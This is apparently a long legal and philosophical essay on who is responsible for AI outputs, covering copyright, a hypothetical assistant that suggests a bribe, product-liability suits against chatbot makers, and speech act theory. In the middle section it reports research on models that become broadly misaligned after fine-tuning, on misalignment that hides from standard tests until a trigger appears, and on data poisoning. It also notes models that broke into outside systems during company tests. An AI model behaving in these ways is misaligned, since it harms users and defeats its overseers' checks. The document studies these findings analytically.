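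The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyright and AI that, with the systems then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. A prompt conveys ideas, and copyright protects only the way someone expresses them. The report gives the example of a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, and the picture included a human hand that nobody had requested. In the Office's view, revising the prompt many times does not make the user the author, because he is still choosing among results whose details he did not determine. A person who gives the same instructions to a human illustrator does not become the author of the drawing either.

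The better-known case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, left open whether the user of an AI system can be the author of its output. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in an image, listing his AI system as the sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, so an AI system cannot be one. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the system, but the court did not consider this because he had not raised it in time.

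By the Copyright Office's standard, the manager in version A is not the author of his bribery plan, since he contributed the idea and the model supplied the details. He would have a stronger claim if he had pasted in his own draft and asked the model to tidy it up, because the Office accepts that people keep their rights in any of their own work that remains visible.

Copyright law's refusal to treat prompting as authorship would not help a user in a criminal trial. Copyright rewards creative contributions, so it matters who made the creative choices. Bribery law is concerned with corrupt offers, and an offer copied from a template is just as corrupt. Copyright law therefore does not refute the view that users are responsible for what they do with an output. But it weakens the claim that prompting is like writing, because that comparison has been examined in more detail there than in any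 other branch of law and has so far been rejected.

### Advice that the user did not ask for

In version B, the manager asks only how to win the contract, and he first encounters the idea of a bribe when he reads the output. This is the main difficulty for the instrument view, because people do not usually read their own writing to find out what it proposes. If the manager is the author, the view implies that he advised himself to commit a crime he had not thought of.

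False accusations lead to the same problem. If Brian Lee's landlord were the author of the chatbot's accusation against Lee, he would also be its only reader, so there would be no publication and no defamation, even though Lee might lose the flat because of it. The problem is worse with dangerous advice. Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with questions that included requests for help with a hangover and a question about scuba diving without training. It would be perverse to say that someone who asked such a question and followed a harmful answer had injured himself with his own words.

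A defender could reply that the user knew the tool was unreliable. He might then have been careless to trust it, but that would not make him the author. The defender could also say that the user steered the model towards the bad output, as Google has argued about one plaintiff in a defamation case, but the manager in version B did not steer the model.

A more promising version of the view drops the claim about prompting and relies on adoption. The text in version B then belongs to nobody until the manager uses it. If he makes the offer, it is his, exactly as in version A, and if he closes the window, he has said nothing. This seems right about the manager, but it leaves out the suggestion itself. A human consultant who proposed the bribe would have done something wrong even if the manager had refused.

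The difference between the two versions can also be hard to see from outside. A manager who hopes the assistant will suggest a bribe might ask only how to win "whatever it takes." His prompt would look almost as innocent as the one in version B. Experiments on delegating dishonesty suggest that such vague instructions appeal to people. Applying the instrument view requires knowing the manager's purpose, which the prompt may not reveal.

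Identifying the user doesn't settle what he intended either. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) contrasts the Perplexity ruling with incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests. The companies had set the tasks, so they were both users and developers. According to the article, a violation of the hacking statute is still unlikely, partly because the statute requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. Under this view, the companies are responsible for what the models did, but they lacked the intent the offence requires.

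### The person who fine-tuned the model

If the manager is not the author of the suggestion in version B, a defender of the view might look for an earlier user. A deployer that fine-tunes a developer's model also uses it, and the emergent misalignment experiments show how much fine-tuning can change a model's answers. Betley and colleagues got malicious answers to innocent questions by training on insecure code, and later work has produced higher rates. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% in the much larger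 Llama 3.3 70B after training on risky financial data.

The assistant's apparent motives in the training data may matter as much as the data's content. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests so that they gave a legitimate purpose for wanting it, such as teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned in their tests. They suggested that the model in the main experiment had learned from examples that made sense only if the assistant was malicious.

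The size of the effect is hard to predict. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Training on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. Model size did not explain the differences. The near-zero result may be due to Qwen's unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method did not touch, and part of the highest score may reflect a general loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so another run could give somewhat different figures. Still, a deployer could not have predicted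 its own risk from someone else's result with a different model.

Testing the finished model would not necessarily reveal the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to what a company might do by accident. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers as Python code. Another model, trained on recipes of which a fifth were for poisonous fish dishes, behaved well until the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. Training on harmless examples, which had repaired a misaligned model in earlier work, did not fully remove the problem. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time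 when the prompt resembled its original training. Even when the insecure code was presented as teaching material, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time to questions that came with a similar teaching purpose.

Suppose the software firm had fine-tuned its assistant on old customer conversations, some of which contained bad advice about procurement. The assistant might pass every general test and misbehave mainly when someone asked about procurement, which is what the manager does. The firm would have done more than the manager to make the assistant suggest a bribe. But it would be odd to call the firm the suggestion's author in the instrument view's sense, because it used the model to build a product and had no message for the manager. It did not want the suggestion, ask for it or see it before he did.

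The more natural complaint is that the firm was careless with its data, and it has become stronger since Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in early 2025, because a firm that fine-tunes models can no longer call it unforeseeable. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise verifying the data they use near the end of training. In their own mixtures, misalignment appeared once about a quarter of the health advice or about three quarters of the code was wrong, though they warn that these are not safe limits. Neither a firm that checked its data and also tested the assistant on procurement questions nor one that ran only a standard test would have written the suggestion, but the first would have a much better defence.

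Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone could deliberately poison training data with examples that look harmless enough to get past a developer's safeguards. The instrument view fits that person much better than it fits the firm or the manager, because he would have intentionally used the model to give strangers criminal advice, even though he could not know the exact words they would read.

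## The view that nobody speaks and the output is a product

A third view holds that no person is saying anything when a model generates text, so nobody wrote the suggestion of a bribe in version B. On this view, courts should treat harm from the text as they treat harm from a faulty ladder, and the company is liable, if at all, as a manufacturer.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that no one communicates through the text that a system like ChatGPT outputs. Lawfare describes two other arguments for the same conclusion. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that speech requires a speaker who knows what he is saying, and no human knows what a model will write until it has written it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models have no intention to communicate. Better prediction of outputs would weaken Austin and Levy's argument, while evidence that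 models have intentions would undermine Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison's without affecting Austin and Levy's.

### What makes a product defective

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a ladder with a cracked rung. A design defect makes every item of that model unsafe. A failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a danger when it should have. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* quotes the California Supreme Court's reasoning that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries, rather than the injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves".

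Manufacturing defects matter little here, because users of a chatbot generally share the same model. Random sampling is part of the design, even if an unlucky output might look like a manufacturing defect. To decide whether a design is defective, courts mainly ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, or whether a feasible alternative design would have avoided the harm at a reasonable cost. The plaintiffs in *Raine*, a suit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, rely on the first test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed the outcome.

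Plaintiffs like design claims partly because suits about words have usually failed. For decades, American courts have refused to hold broadcasters, musicians and game designers liable for what their audiences did. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), for example, a Florida court rejected a claim that television had addicted a boy to violence, which he then imitated. If the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers the words, a plaintiff usually has to show that they fall within a narrow exception such as incitement. A design claim is about what the company did before the conversation began. It doesn't require a guilty state of mind, and it may help a plaintiff avoid Section 230.

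The resulting complaints look much alike. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains seven claims. Two allege strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, two allege negligence on the same grounds, and the other three concern unfair competition and other forms of negligence. None is for defamation, incitement or bad advice as such.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

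In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether a claim of this kind could proceed. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. The app was then rated for ages 12 and over. According to the complaint, he became dependent on it, and his conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones* became romantic and sometimes sexual. His mental health declined, and a therapist who did not know about the app attributed this to social media. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence, so she had to take Garcia's allegations as true.

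#### The First Amendment defence

Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech. It did not argue that the chatbot had rights or present itself as the speaker. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the company quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". The company also compared the suit with earlier failed ones about music, films and video games. Relying on users' rights was shrewd because it let the company claim First Amendment protection without accepting the words as its own. Eric Goldman's blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* remarks that if the defendants were neither listeners nor publishers, their First Amendment role was unclear.

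Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* recounts Garcia's reply that the outputs were computations and that a right to listen depends on a human speaker. Her lawyers cited a 1983 appeal about Blackie, whose owners exhibited him as a talking cat. The court in that case had observed that a cat is not a person with constitutional rights. Judge Conway cited the same case in a footnote about the chatbot.

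Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not buy from her. But the company also had to show that the output was speech, and she wrote that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She wanted to know how chatbots resemble video games, not just whether they do, because the Supreme Court had protected games for communicating ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue.

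Judge Conway found some guidance in Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett had asked whether a platform makes any expressive choice of its own when it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Her opinion is weak support because she wrote only for herself and did not answer the question. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News overstated this by reporting that she had said large language models are not speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* more accurately ties her refusal to the early stage of the case.

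#### The app as a product

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service and therefore not subject to product liability. Judge Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, but noted that those courts distinguish ideas from whatever delivers them. A Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a pedestrian claimed that it had distracted the driver who hit him, because the claim did not concern any idea in the app.

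Garcia's complaint was partly about what the characters had written, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. It also alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and imitated human habits such as stuttering. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

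The judge also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. A consumer-protection claim about characters that insisted they were real people also went forward. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The judge's treatment of Google bears on cases involving two companies, which the view that the company speaks handles badly. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed technology and essential computing power to the app. The judge allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component part. Such a maker is liable if the part is defective, or if it played a substantial role in building the part into a product and this made the product defective. A developer whose faulty model ends up in a hundred assistants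 would be in much the same position as a firm that supplies faulty brakes to a hundred car makers, and nobody would have to ask which company had spoken to the user.

The two halves of the order are hard to reconcile, though. If the output is nobody's expression, the court had no obvious reason to exclude the "ideas or expressions" in it from the product claims, but if it is expression, the First Amendment defence needs a proper answer. A judge can leave this open on a motion to dismiss but hardly at trial. Garcia's complaint has a similar problem, because one passage refers to what the defendants "said to Sewell through their C.AI product".

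#### How the case ended

The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, claimed in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the judge had reached the core issue of whether the model is a defective product. The judge had decided only that Garcia could try to prove that it is. Character Technologies sought an immediate appeal on the speech question. Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reports that the judge rejected four outside briefs on that request as unhelpful. She refused the appeal on 15 July. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go on even if the higher court disagreed with her, and that the higher court would have to examine the factual allegations.

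ABC 17 News reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other suits in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The order therefore remains the view of one trial judge at an early stage, which other courts may follow or ignore.

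### The product argument in other courts

A federal judge in Illinois had rejected the distinction between design and content a month before *Garcia*. The plaintiffs in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* said that video game companies had made their games addictive and could have fixed the addictive features without changing any content. The judge compared this to telling authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers and claiming that their books' content was unaffected. He also held that the First Amendment applied because humans had developed the algorithms and intended the words and images the algorithms generated. That reasoning fits a scripted game better than a language model, because a language model's developers do not choose its sentences.

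The same arguments arose earlier over social media, and courts in California disagreed about them. In 2023, a federal judge handling suits over teenage addiction declined to treat whole platforms as products and instead considered each function separately. In similar claims before the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms were not products, but that neither the First Amendment nor federal immunity barred the negligence claims. Her ruling suggests that plaintiffs may need the product label less than they suppose. In March 2026, a jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube over the design of their platforms.

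Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, interprets *Garcia* as extending the function-by-function approach from social media to AI systems. The next big test will likely be the suits against OpenAI. On 3 February 2026 a California judge grouped several of them under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), though the title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review reports that there were twelve by May, and that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". OpenAI has taken the same position in suits over the Florida State University shooting.

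On 13 April 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let another suit against OpenAI proceed, brought by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself. The ruling was procedural, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI wanted the federal court to wait for a state case about the mother's death, but the judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything. Florida has also taken the product approach in its own lawsuit against OpenAI, which Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use as a model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, which avoids the argument over whether it is a service.

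### Whether the Constitution protects words that nobody said

Salib wants to make room for safety laws. A law meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks has to limit what they output, and courts might strike it down if outputs are protected speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson defend protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), although Lemley and Henderson also co-wrote the article on liability that features Brian Lee. The three base their defense largely on the rights of people who read the output and people who use a model to create their own speech. Aswad's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) describes these users' rights as the minimum that some defenders of protection claim.

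It is easy to accept that the right to create speech protects someone who has a model draft a leaflet and then hands it out. That right is harder to apply to the manager in version B, who only asked a question. The right to receive speech covers him too, and it does not obviously require a speaker. This is a serious problem for Salib, because one can agree that nobody communicates and still hold that the government may not stop people from reading the output.

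Garcia's answer was that listeners' rights depend on there being a human speaker. The precedents do not settle this. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any, but people had written the propaganda. Whether that matters depends on why the law protects listeners. Human authorship is unnecessary if the purpose is to give readers information they need to make up their own minds, but essential if the purpose is to protect an exchange between people.

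*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech group FIRE, goes further and claims rights for developers. FIRE argues that the output carries developers' expression because they choose the training material and fine-tune the model. It compares them to the organisers of a parade, whom the Supreme Court treated as speakers because they chose who could march. But the organisers knew which groups they were admitting, whereas a developer doesn't know what its model will write to a particular user. Companies may also not want to make this argument, because a developer that claims the output as its own expression to gain protection can hardly disown it when the output is a false accusation.

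FIRE also argues that if outputs are not speech, they cannot defame anyone. A supporter of the product view could accept that and say Brian Lee should sue under product liability law instead, but this would help him little, because that law normally compensates physical injury and property damage, not lost reputation. FIRE is more persuasive about what governments might do. Without any protection, a legislature could forbid models to criticise officials, or require them to omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from answers about military history. That is a strong reason to protect someone's rights, but protecting readers' rights would be enough to prevent such laws.

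Opponents of protection often argue from copyright. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado that filed a brief for Garcia, argued that if the law denies copyright to text without a human author, it should deny that text free-speech protection too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case, setting his machine to run political attack ads with no further instructions and then claiming that a ban violates his freedom of speech. It would be odd for him to succeed as the speaker of messages that, under copyright law, he did not write. But voters who wanted to read those messages would have a separate claim, and copyright has no real equivalent to it.

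Whether the output is speech or a product matters less than either side suggests. Lyons (2026) points out in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the First Amendment has never protected every kind of statement, and that a company could still be liable for a demonstrably false statement about a person. Protection would matter most where the words are true, fictional, or merely harmful to the reader, as in *Garcia*.

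### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also start from the fact that AI programs lack human intentions, but they focus less on the output than on a loophole. If a company replaces an employee with a program, the same harmful act may no longer break a rule that requires intent. They would close the loophole with objective standards, under which liability depends on whether the conduct meets the law's requirements, not on what anyone intended. In their view, the program acts for the people who design, deploy and use it, and those people, whom they call "the real parties in interest", are responsible rather than the program.

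For version B, a court would ask whether the software firm had taken reasonable precautions against such suggestions, not whether the assistant meant to recommend a bribe. This approach improves on treating the assistant as a product because it can reach a careless user or deployer as well as a manufacturer. It also works for services, so nobody has to argue about whether ChatGPT is a product.

The product view is less suited to crime. Convicting the AI firm's staff of aiding bribery because their precautions were inadequate would remove the requirement of a guilty mind, which protects people from serious punishment for accidents. In defamation, the Constitution requires actual malice when the victim is a public figure, so legislators could not replace that standard with reasonable care.

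Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep intention in the law. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They point to experiments in which autonomous agents kept to their goals and developed strategies. Such behaviour could matter for an agent that works on a task for days. A single suggestion in reply to one question would provide much less behaviour from which to infer an intention, and Ayres and Balkin's question about precautions seems easier to answer in that case.

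### Defining a defect without judging the words

The product view lets courts assess some design features without judging what a chatbot's words mean. For example, a judge can decide whether an app should check ages or limit the time children spend on it without reading any conversations. But Garcia would hardly have had a case without the conversations, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the defect claims were really a complaint about a chatbot's words.

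One way to separate the claims is to ask whether fixing the alleged defect would change what the model writes. Adding an age check would not change it. McGuireWoods (2025) summarises a harder case, a suit against OpenAI by the parents of a young man who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation over to a human when no human was there. A court has to read that message, but only to compare it with what the software did. The parents also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to validate their son's suicidal thinking. To assess that claim, the court has to read what the model wrote and decide whether it was the wrong thing to write to him.

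The technology makes this difficulty worse. An engineer can find the weak part in a ladder, but a model's output does not trace back to any specific piece of programming, as the National Law Review notes. Often the evidence of a defect is the output itself, and the safer alternative design is a model that would have written something else. The fine-tuning experiments suggest a partial solution. If the software firm's assistant suggests bribes and the same model did not do so before fine-tuning, an expert can identify the firm's training data as the fault, and a different dataset could have avoided it, but someone still has to read the answers and classify them as bad.

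A product claim can succeed even if it requires a court to judge words, since a maker can be liable for a wrong dose on a medicine label. The claim is harder to make when the customer bought only the words. In the leading American case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to pick mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to apply strict liability. It treated the printed book as a product but not the ideas in it, and worried that publishers facing such liability would hold back useful work. It also found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

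Earlier decisions had treated faulty aeronautical charts as products. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from those charts, reasoning that a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed to produce might also be a product, though it did not have to decide that.

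Someone who uploads a photograph of a mushroom and asks a chatbot whether to eat it is using the model much as a pilot uses a chart, while someone who asks about the history of mushroom picking is reading it like the encyclopedia. Courts would therefore have to apply the distinction in *Winter* to each use of a model rather than to the model as a whole, and would again be looking at what the user asked and what the model wrote. Putnam's defence that it had relied on an author also fits a chatbot badly, because a developer has no author to point to. Liability could still hold back useful work even if nobody is speaking, because a company that fears it will make its model more cautious with everyone.

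The limits on compensation matter more for most of the output in question. The product claims so far mostly concern deaths, the kind of harm product law was made for. Brian Lee has lost his reputation, and Moffatt lost the difference between two fares. If the manager pays the bribe and wins the contract, the honest bidders lose business. Florida extends strict liability to bystanders, as Judge Conway's order mentions, but American courts generally do not use it to compensate purely financial losses. A further problem in version A is that the assistant did exactly what its user wanted, so calling it defective means judging that it should have refused him.

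## Whether a machine can assert, advise or incite

On a fourth view, the machine itself is the speaker. If the manager's assistant can advise him to pay a bribe, then version B has an adviser, even though no human thought of the bribe. Speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do with words, offers the most exact accounts of what advising involves. Its founders had only human speakers in mind, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can meet the conditions they set for advising.

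### What speakers do with words

In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin noted that people often use sentences to do something other than describe the world, such as making a promise by saying "I promise to visit you." He at first contrasted such sentences with statements, but gave up the contrast because making a statement is also an act. As Green and Michel explain in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), someone who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania takes on a commitment, and others can accuse him of error if the claim is false.

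Austin eventually distinguished three acts that a speaker usually performs at once. Suppose a human consultant tells the manager, "You should pay the official." The locutionary act is uttering a sentence with that meaning. The illocutionary act, which philosophers now usually call the speech act, is what the consultant does in uttering it, here advising. The perlocutionary act is the effect he has by uttering it, such as persuading or shocking the manager. The locutionary act can occur without the others. An actor who says the line on stage advises nobody, and neither does a man talking in his sleep. Models generate well-formed sentences, so the dispute is mainly about whether they perform illocutionary acts in generating them.

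In 1969, John Searle set out conditions for each kind of speech act. To assert something, a speaker needs some evidence for it, and his words must count as an undertaking that it is true. To advise, he needs some reason to think that an action would benefit the hearer, and his words must count as an undertaking that the action is in the hearer's interest. A sincere speaker also believes what he says, but an insincere adviser still advises, because he has given the undertaking.

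Searle once wrote that advising is more like telling someone what is best for him, but he later classed advice with orders and requests. *DRInQ* (2026), a study of implied meaning that borrows his categories, does the same. His earlier view seems closer to ordinary advice, since a doctor can advise an operation without trying to make the patient have it. If that view is right, most of what philosophers say about assertion by machines also applies to advice.

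Inciting requires more than advising does. Green and Michel count an act as illocutionary only if a speaker can perform it by saying, and meaning, that he is performing it. "I advise you to pay" and "I urge you to pay" pass this test, but nobody incites a crowd by saying "I incite you". To incite people is to urge them to act in the hope that they will, so it combines an illocutionary act, urging, with an aim at a perlocutionary effect, getting them to act. Someone who doesn't care whether the crowd acts is therefore not inciting it, though a consultant can give advice without caring whether his client takes it.

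Wording alone does not show which act a speaker has performed. A question can serve as a warning or an invitation, as *DRInQ* notes. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) explains that a request has more force the more strongly the speaker insists on it. A model can generate insistent wording without anyone insisting on anything.

H. P. Grice supplied the other main idea in 1957 with his analysis of what it is for a speaker to mean something. The speaker must intend to produce a belief in the hearer, intend the hearer to recognise that intention, and intend the recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for the belief. In one of Grice's examples, someone secretly leaves another man's handkerchief at a crime scene so that the police will suspect the handkerchief's owner. This person has not told the police anything, because the plan works only if they do not recognise the intention behind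 it. P. F. Strawson combined the two theories in 1964 by proposing that many speech acts, including assertion, consist in uttering a sentence with such intentions.

### Whether speaking requires intentions

Grice's analysis leads directly to an argument against machine speech. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024), a paper on whether chatbots assert anything, illustrates the argument with ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The sentence is true, but the ants have not told anyone anything, because they did not intend to produce speech. If models also lack intentions, they have not told anyone anything either, though their outputs are useful far more often than the ants' tracks.

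Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, had reached a similar conclusion about an imaginary talking machine in 1973. He thought that asserting something involves choosing whether one's words match one's beliefs, so a machine that cannot choose to lie cannot really assert. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, replies that a machine can be insincere in a derivative sense. He imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The example shows that deceit can reach a driver through a machine, but the deceivers are the retailer and the engineers.

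*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models cannot perform speech acts because they cannot learn or understand causal relations. On this argument, performing speech acts requires understanding other minds, which means understanding how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. The weak point is the claim about causes. Models now find and repair faults in computer programs, which seems to require working out what causes what, and anyone who denies that they understand causes has to explain how else they do it.

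*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) suggests that chatbots may lack the intention to communicate because they have the wrong goals and respond too little to whether communication has succeeded. But their output seems meaningful, and according to traditional theories, an utterance is meaningful only if its speaker has that intention. These three claims cannot all be true. Anyone who is sure that a chatbot's bribery plan means something and that no intention lies behind it has to revise the traditional theories.

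Grice's conditions seem too demanding even for people, which is an independent reason to revise them. Green and Michel give the example of a tax official in Missouri who writes to a taxpayer that she still owes $198. The official probably doesn't intend her to recognise his intentions, but the letter still informs and warns her. Green and Michel therefore follow the philosopher David Armstrong in replacing intentions with objectives, which they think a system could have without being conscious. To have an objective, a system must represent how the world should be changed and have the concepts and powers of inference to make sense of that representation.

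Green and Michel wrote in 2022 that such a machine was possible but, as far as they knew, did not yet exist. Under their standard, the question is partly empirical.

### Whether speaking requires someone to hold to account

Other theories define assertion by the commitment it creates, regardless of what the speaker thinks or intends. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig writes that a person who asserts something gives her audience permission to rely on it, and the audience can call her to account if she did not believe it. Under a commitment-based theory, the assistant's output could count as an assertion even if the assistant lacks the intentions Grice requires, but there must be someone whom the manager can call to account.

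Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements that a system must meet to be able to assert. First, its outputs must have the function of describing how things are. A model that has only learned to predict the next word fails this requirement, but fine-tuning for accuracy may give its outputs that function. Second, the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it for false statements. Williams and Bayne explain that this requires that people track the system's credibility, that the system is sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility is bad for it.

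Today's models arguably meet the first two of these conditions. Users learn which chatbots to trust, and developers use people's ratings to change how a model behaves. But Butlin and Viebahn think a bad rating is in no sense bad for the model, because the model has no interests. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users have reported enough wrong readings by pressing a button. The thermometer adjusts in response to criticism, but it would be odd to say that anyone had punished it or that it had asserted the temperature.

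The comparison is persuasive, but the argument makes machine speech depend on whether a system can have interests. Butlin and Viebahn think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have them, and those questions are harder than the original one. If a chatbot loses credibility, its company can lose customers, but that harm falls on the company, which is a reason to look for the commitment in the company.

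Williams and Bayne think both sides are partly right. They give three reasons for taking machine assertion seriously. First, chatbots exist partly to provide information. Second, they seem to do different things with text, since people who complain that a model makes things up do not complain when it writes a story they asked for. Third, chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their statements when challenged, much as people do.

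Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, in imperfect form, and Williams and Bayne find similar partial abilities in models. In one experiment they cite, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Changing these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which suggests that the patterns function partly as beliefs. Another team found internal states that trigger particular tasks, such as translation, and so function partly as intentions. The evidence that models understand other minds was weaker, though it came from models that are now old.

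Green and Michel had already objected to the idea of partial speech acts, because a person has either promised or not promised. The toddler example answers that objection well, since it would be arbitrary to name the day on which a child first asserts something. It is less helpful to a judge, who would still have to decide who answers for the advice if the assistant in version B half-advised the bribe. Adults correct a toddler partly because they expect her to become someone who can answer for what she says, and until then her parents usually deal with the consequences.

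In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suspect that the theories are at fault, because philosophers built them around human beings. They suggest that a more abstract notion of saying something might fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to develop this notion and show that it is better than the existing ones. Otherwise, a theory could make any machine a speaker by dropping any requirement the machine doesn't meet.

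### Something weaker than testimony

Freiman and Miller approached the question from the hearer's side in 2020. In a passage that Green and Michel quote, they ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn the gate number either way. Freiman and Miller call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion". Green and Michel find this puzzling because the example, if it works, shows that the announcement is an assertion and needs no new name. They also object that the example assumes that only the function of the words matters, which is the point in dispute.

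*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) takes the idea of quasi-assertion more seriously. A speaker's beliefs and intentions might make no difference to how his audience learns from him, and if so, it would matter little that a machine has none. The paper still denies that models assert, on the grounds that they are not cooperative speakers. Someone who asks for directions normally relies on the other person trying to help, but it is less clear what the manager relies on when he reads the assistant's reply.

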